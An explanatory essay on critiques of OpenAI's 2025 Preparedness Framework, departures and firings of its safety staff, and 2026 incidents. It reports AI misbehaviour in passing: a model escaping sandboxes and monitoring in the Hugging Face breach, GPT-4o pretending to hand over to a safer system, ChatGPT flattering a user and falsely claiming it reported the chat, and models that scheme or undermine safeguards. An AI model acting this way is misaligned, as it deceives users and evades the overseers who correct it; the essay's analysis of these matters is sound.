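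He replied that the remedy depends on people who may have been talking to the model. It might already have convinced the staff who would have to withdraw it, or the officials who could order them to, that it was harmless or even that it wasn't especially persuasive. A harm that was easy to reverse in theory might then continue because nobody wanted to reverse it.

How far this argument applies depends on how persuasive models become. OpenAI noticed the flattering version of GPT-4o and withdrew it within days, so correcting a problem after release can work when the influence is mild. Mowshowitz accepted that harms people can fix after they start may not belong in the framework, but he expected persuasion to cause trouble well below the old Critical level.

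Others thought OpenAI was right to drop the category. An unnamed safety researcher at another organisation told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and that terms of service are a reasonable way to handle it. The LessWrong analysis also favours the removal, despite some worry about manipulation and deception, and says the "unknown unknowns" category never made sense. OpenAI could have answered much of Mowshowitz's complaint by making persuasion a research category, which it uses for risks it can't yet measure well. It now covers "harmful manipulation" in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, which explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

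Mowshowitz also doubted that ordinary safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and identity checks, would be enough for High models, let alone Critical ones. He expected several layers of them to make misuse much harder and gain time, but said nobody knows how to make them robust. OpenAI's approach to a model that tries to undermine its safeguards is to make them strong enough to withstand it, and this alarmed him most. He saw such a model as misaligned and dangerous, and asked why anyone would consider releasing it. He accepted this approach as a backup but called it "madness" as the main plan.

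The LessWrong analysis gives OpenAI more credit here. Under the 2023 framework, the company would add safeguards to a model and run the dangerous-capability tests again. A model that refused every plain question would pass, even if a user could get the answers with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. Under the new version, OpenAI tests how robust the safeguards are. The new version also addresses misaligned models during internal use, which the old one covered in one sentence, and applies to important agents that only OpenAI's staff use. But the analysis finds that OpenAI never says how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and warns, much as METR did, that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model isn't scheming.

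The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 showed a different weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it underestimated what the model could do. The 2025 framework had already listed the danger of a model with strong cyber skills getting past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, so a longer list of threats would not have helped. The breach better supports another of Mowshowitz's points, that precautions must be in place before a model reaches a dangerous level.

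### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, can act without the group, and appoints its members. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Mowshowitz summed this up as "It's Sam Altman's call" and doubted that the board would overrule Altman. He wanted the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto. The LessWrong analysis similarly advises readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants.

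The 2023 framework had also left the final decision to OpenAI's leadership, so Candela could not have blocked a release while he held the post. This limits what his move could have changed. Mowshowitz doesn't mention him in the review.

Mowshowitz still thanked OpenAI for laying out its plans, thought the new biological and chemical thresholds made more sense, and was glad that work on safeguards would start before the dangerous capabilities arrived. He also credited the company with being clear that the document doesn't bind it, which he thought much better than making insincere promises. Overall, though, he wrote that version 2 "still feels on net like a step backwards".

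### The Critical level

Mowshowitz thought most of the risk lay at the Critical level and that OpenAI was paying it too little attention. OpenAI lists two signs that a model has reached that level in self-improvement. The first, meant to give earlier warning, is a superhuman research agent. The second is that AI makes a generation's progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. At four weeks per generation, three months would produce about three new generations before OpenAI recognised that the model had reached the Critical level. Mowshowitz expected at least four, because each model would speed up work on the next. He acknowledged that the second sign is only a backstop.

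In 2025 Mowshowitz was "not at all confident" that Critical models were far away, and he read the framework as a plan to release even those once safeguards were in place. Both judgements held up in September 2026, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, judged its safeguards sufficient, and released it two days later. The release doesn't show whether the safeguards are as weak as he feared.

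OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it doesn't appear to have published a third version by early December 2026. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as after release.

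## What former staff said in public, and who else left in 2025

On 11 April 2025, the day the Financial Times article appeared, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court in California to accept an amicus brief in Elon Musk's suit against the company. An amicus brief is a submission by people who are not parties to the case. Adler signed it, along with Rosie Campbell, who had run dangerous-capability tests with him, and Daniel Kokotajlo. The other nine were Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Mowshowitz counted eleven signers, but the brief has twelve.

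OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. By early 2025 it planned to end that control, and Musk was suing to stop it. The signers supported him on this point. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly told staff that the nonprofit's control was critical to the mission, and had used it to recruit people who might otherwise have gone to Google or Anthropic. They argued that without that control, the company would have more reason to cut corners on safety and little reason to keep its charter's promise to stand aside for a rival close to AGI.

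The signers could report firsthand what their managers had told them, but they were predicting what the company would do if freed from the nonprofit's control. That control had already failed as a safeguard once. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, but within days he was back and most of the board was gone. Mowshowitz concluded in his April post on OpenAI that Altman had proved the board could not fire him.

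Mowshowitz wrote only one paragraph about the brief itself. He relayed the journalist Timothy Lee's point that people don't need to care about existential risk to see that OpenAI's plans for its nonprofit were "highly not cool". He thought Musk's case came down to that. He added that a state attorney general could bring a broader case, asking whether the nonprofit was getting fair compensation for its assets and whether its charitable purpose would survive.

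OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said the nonprofit would keep control, and in October it completed a restructuring on those terms that gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company. The signers got much of what they had asked for, at least formally. The title of Mowshowitz's post that month called the restructuring potentially the largest theft in human history. He thought the nonprofit had given up a claim on future profits worth far more than its new stake. Musk's suit still went to trial in 2026, as Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted.

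### Adler's work after OpenAI

Adler's January posts were about the whole industry, but most of what he published afterwards was about particular products, and much of it was tests that an outsider could run. In June 2025 he had GPT-4o act as software that people relied on for their safety, such as a guide for scuba divers. He then told it that a safer system was available and let it choose whether to hand over to that system or only pretend to. It pretended 72% of the time in one version of the test and 18% in another. The gap suggests that the wording mattered a great deal. Adler did not see the behaviour in o3.

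That autumn Adler analysed the chat logs of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had convinced for weeks that he had made a great mathematical discovery. Using automated checks that OpenAI had helped develop, Adler found that more than 85% of a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks. When Brooks realised the discovery wasn't real, ChatGPT told him it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do.

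Adler reached his largest audience on 28 October 2025, with an essay in the New York Times. Two weeks earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems associated with ChatGPT and would soon allow erotica for verified adults. Adler recalled that in 2021 his product safety team found that over 30% of players' conversations in a customer's adventure game were explicitly lewd, and that OpenAI then banned erotic uses of its models. He did not object in principle to adults having such material, but he doubted that the mental health problems were under control and wanted OpenAI to prove that they were.

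The day before, OpenAI had published its first estimates of how common the problems were. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Adler welcomed the figures but pointed out that OpenAI had given nothing to compare them with. If the first figure had been 0.3% in the spring, OpenAI would have halved the problem, and if it had been 0.1%, the problem would have grown by half. He asked OpenAI to report regularly, as YouTube and Meta already do on harmful content.

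This demand is more modest than the regulation he had hoped for in January, and it is easier to judge whether OpenAI has met it. Adler later took a role at Guidelight AI Standards.

### The exits of 2025

Few senior safety staff are on record as leaving OpenAI in 2025. Gizmodo has compared leading safety work there to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers. But its timeline lists only Andrea Vallone's departure between Miles Brundage's in October 2024 and the end of the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, though the writer admits the list may be incomplete. The table adds Adler, who announced his exit in 2025, and Tom Cunningham, whose work was close to safety.

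| Person | Post | Left | Became public | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Adler | Safety researcher, AGI readiness | Mid-November 2024 | 27 January 2025, in his own posts | None, though he warned about the race |
| Tom Cunningham | Economic researcher | September 2025 | December 2025, in Wired | OpenAI was drifting from impartial research towards advocacy |
| Andrea Vallone | Head of model policy, a safety research team | End of 2025 | November 2025, in Wired | None in public |

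Vallone's team worked on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress or too attached to it, and led the work behind the estimates that Adler discussed. Two anonymous people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission, according to Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. Vallone did not comment, and may not have seen it that way. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint, that OpenAI was asking its testers to do the impossible. Vallone went to Anthropic to do similar work.

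Cunningham studied the effects of AI on the economy, so his departure isn't a safety exit in the sense of someone giving up work on dangerous models. But he described much the same pressure that Kokotajlo, who had worked in a different part of the company, described a year earlier. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as raise problems. Cunningham joined METR.

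Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who gave up the preparedness job in the spring, is not in the table because he stayed at the company.

### Mowshowitz's explanation

Mowshowitz has said both that OpenAI forces safety staff out and that they leave because they can't do much there, and he tends to combine the two explanations. In *AI #101*, he accused the company of systematically forcing out many of its best safety researchers, then wrote that many top people had concluded they "could not meaningfully advance safety at OpenAI". In April he wrote that Altman had "de facto purged OpenAI of his enemies" after surviving the attempt to fire him, and that most of the senior people worried about existential risk had decided, one by one, that they couldn't do much on the inside and had resigned to continue elsewhere.

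A purge requires someone who wants people gone and acts on it, but people can lose hope without anyone intending it, for instance because the company is growing fast and focuses mostly on products. Both accounts can be true if managers withhold resources from a team until its members give up. Mowshowitz's example is the Superalignment team, which OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power the company had secured. He says the company never delivered this before it dissolved the team.

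His view of the exits fits the career advice he gave before most of them. In April 2024 he told Rob Wiblin, on the podcast of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, that people worried about extinction could reasonably work at a lab if the job was in safety and they had judged for themselves that the lab's safety work was real and would not end up making its models more capable. He strongly opposed going to work on advancing the models to gain experience or a little influence, and thought 80,000 Hours was too willing to recommend it. He said that only a few hundred or a few thousand people in the world do that work, and that a worried person should not be one of them.

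Adler's jobs met the first of these conditions. The second can change after someone has joined, and Mowshowitz in effect says that it did at OpenAI. On his advice, a safety researcher who comes to agree with him should leave. But if everyone who agrees leaves, the remaining safety staff will be less worried, and outsiders will lose the people most likely to tell them when something is wrong. Mowshowitz seems to recognize this problem, since in the same passage of *AI #101* he offered to help those still trying from inside.

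### Testing the explanation

Ordinary turnover could account for many of the departures. AI researchers are in great demand, and TechCrunch's *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* describes staff moving between labs, including three top executives who left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in a single day. In January 2025, Mowshowitz answered a defence of OpenAI by Jerry Tworek, who worked there but was not on the safety staff. Tworek left a year later, after seven years at the company, to research models that keep learning.

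The exits of 2024 are hard to explain as ordinary turnover. Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. If a technology company loses 15% of its staff in a normal year (an assumed figure), a group of 30 should lose four or five people, but this one lost about 14. Ordinary turnover could explain the two or three exits of 2025, because OpenAI was much bigger by then, and a company with 100 safety staff would lose 15 a year at the same rate. The evidence for Mowshowitz's explanation therefore comes almost entirely from 2024, and the exits of 2025 add little beyond what the departing staff said.

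Kokotajlo's account of the 2024 departures also suggests that people left because they lost hope, not because they were purged. He said they gave up individually, without coordinating. He suspected that most of them shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, though he said he couldn't speak for them all.

At least one earlier departure was closer to a purge. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that OpenAI told him a major reason for the firing was a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to the firing.

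Jan Leike went to Anthropic in 2024, and Vallone followed in 2026. They probably wouldn't have joined another lab in the race if they thought safety work was hopeless at all of them. Their moves fit Mowshowitz's claim that the trouble is with OpenAI in particular, but good job offers would explain them just as well. People also move in the other direction, and OpenAI hired its current head of preparedness from Anthropic. People leaving other AI companies have voiced alarm too. Tech Brew (2026), covering a cluster of exits across several AI companies in February 2026, acknowledged that turnover is normal at big technology firms but argued that so many exits in a short time pointed to a wider ethical problem.

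The people who stayed are the best evidence against Mowshowitz's April claim, at least as a description of later years. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, 394 of its employees signed a petition to slow down the most advanced AI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. All three had joined the safety staff after the 2024 exodus, from a government institute or other safety groups, and they wrote that they had been free to raise concerns and disagree openly. So OpenAI could still attract worried people, and some of them thought they were getting things done.

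Former staff's silence is hard to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked leavers to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After Kelsey Piper exposed the terms in Vox, Altman apologised and OpenAI released most former staff from them. A reader of Mowshowitz's April post thought the terms reflected worse on Altman than any of the failings Mowshowitz listed, because they put pressure on Altman's own colleagues.

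We can therefore infer very little from a polite or missing explanation before that date. Adler and Vallone left after it, so their silence about their reasons is slightly more informative. But people also keep quiet because they want to stay on good terms with friends, hold shares in the company or have a new employer to consider. Mowshowitz can reasonably discount the early leavers' silence, but he can't count it as support.

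### October 2026

David Robinson did explain his departure, in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his main argument from TechCrunch. He said OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its guardrails, which guarantees occasional failures that grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safeguards.

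This is close to what Mowshowitz had said about rushed releases in 2025, and it comes from someone who wrote the safety reports. Robinson also mentioned that he was among the company's longest-serving employees. Growth alone could explain that, even without an exodus. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, only about 9% of its employees will have been there for at least three and a half years.

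Two days before the essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who later wrote the open letter. The Journal's sources said the three had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

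Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. In the letter, he says that senior people knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The company accused Wang of accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it, but they had not. She also said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

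OpenAI's answers are not entirely consistent. It told Forlini that the three had committed several violations and did not link the firings to METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) paraphrases the company as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of it. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. OpenAI has published no specifics, so outsiders can't tell whether the three broke a clear rule, an unclear one or none. The three wrote that OpenAI was making up its policies for the investigation as it went along.

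The firings matter more to Mowshowitz's explanation than any exit of 2025. OpenAI forced these researchers out, and they had not lost hope of doing useful work there. Whether it did so because of their views on safety is disputed. Korbak and colleagues feared that the company would use the firings as a pretext to drop METR. That has not happened, and in November OpenAI invited METR, among other groups, to assess it from inside. Korbak and colleagues also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. Without such rules, even a justified dismissal would lead the remaining researchers to say less.
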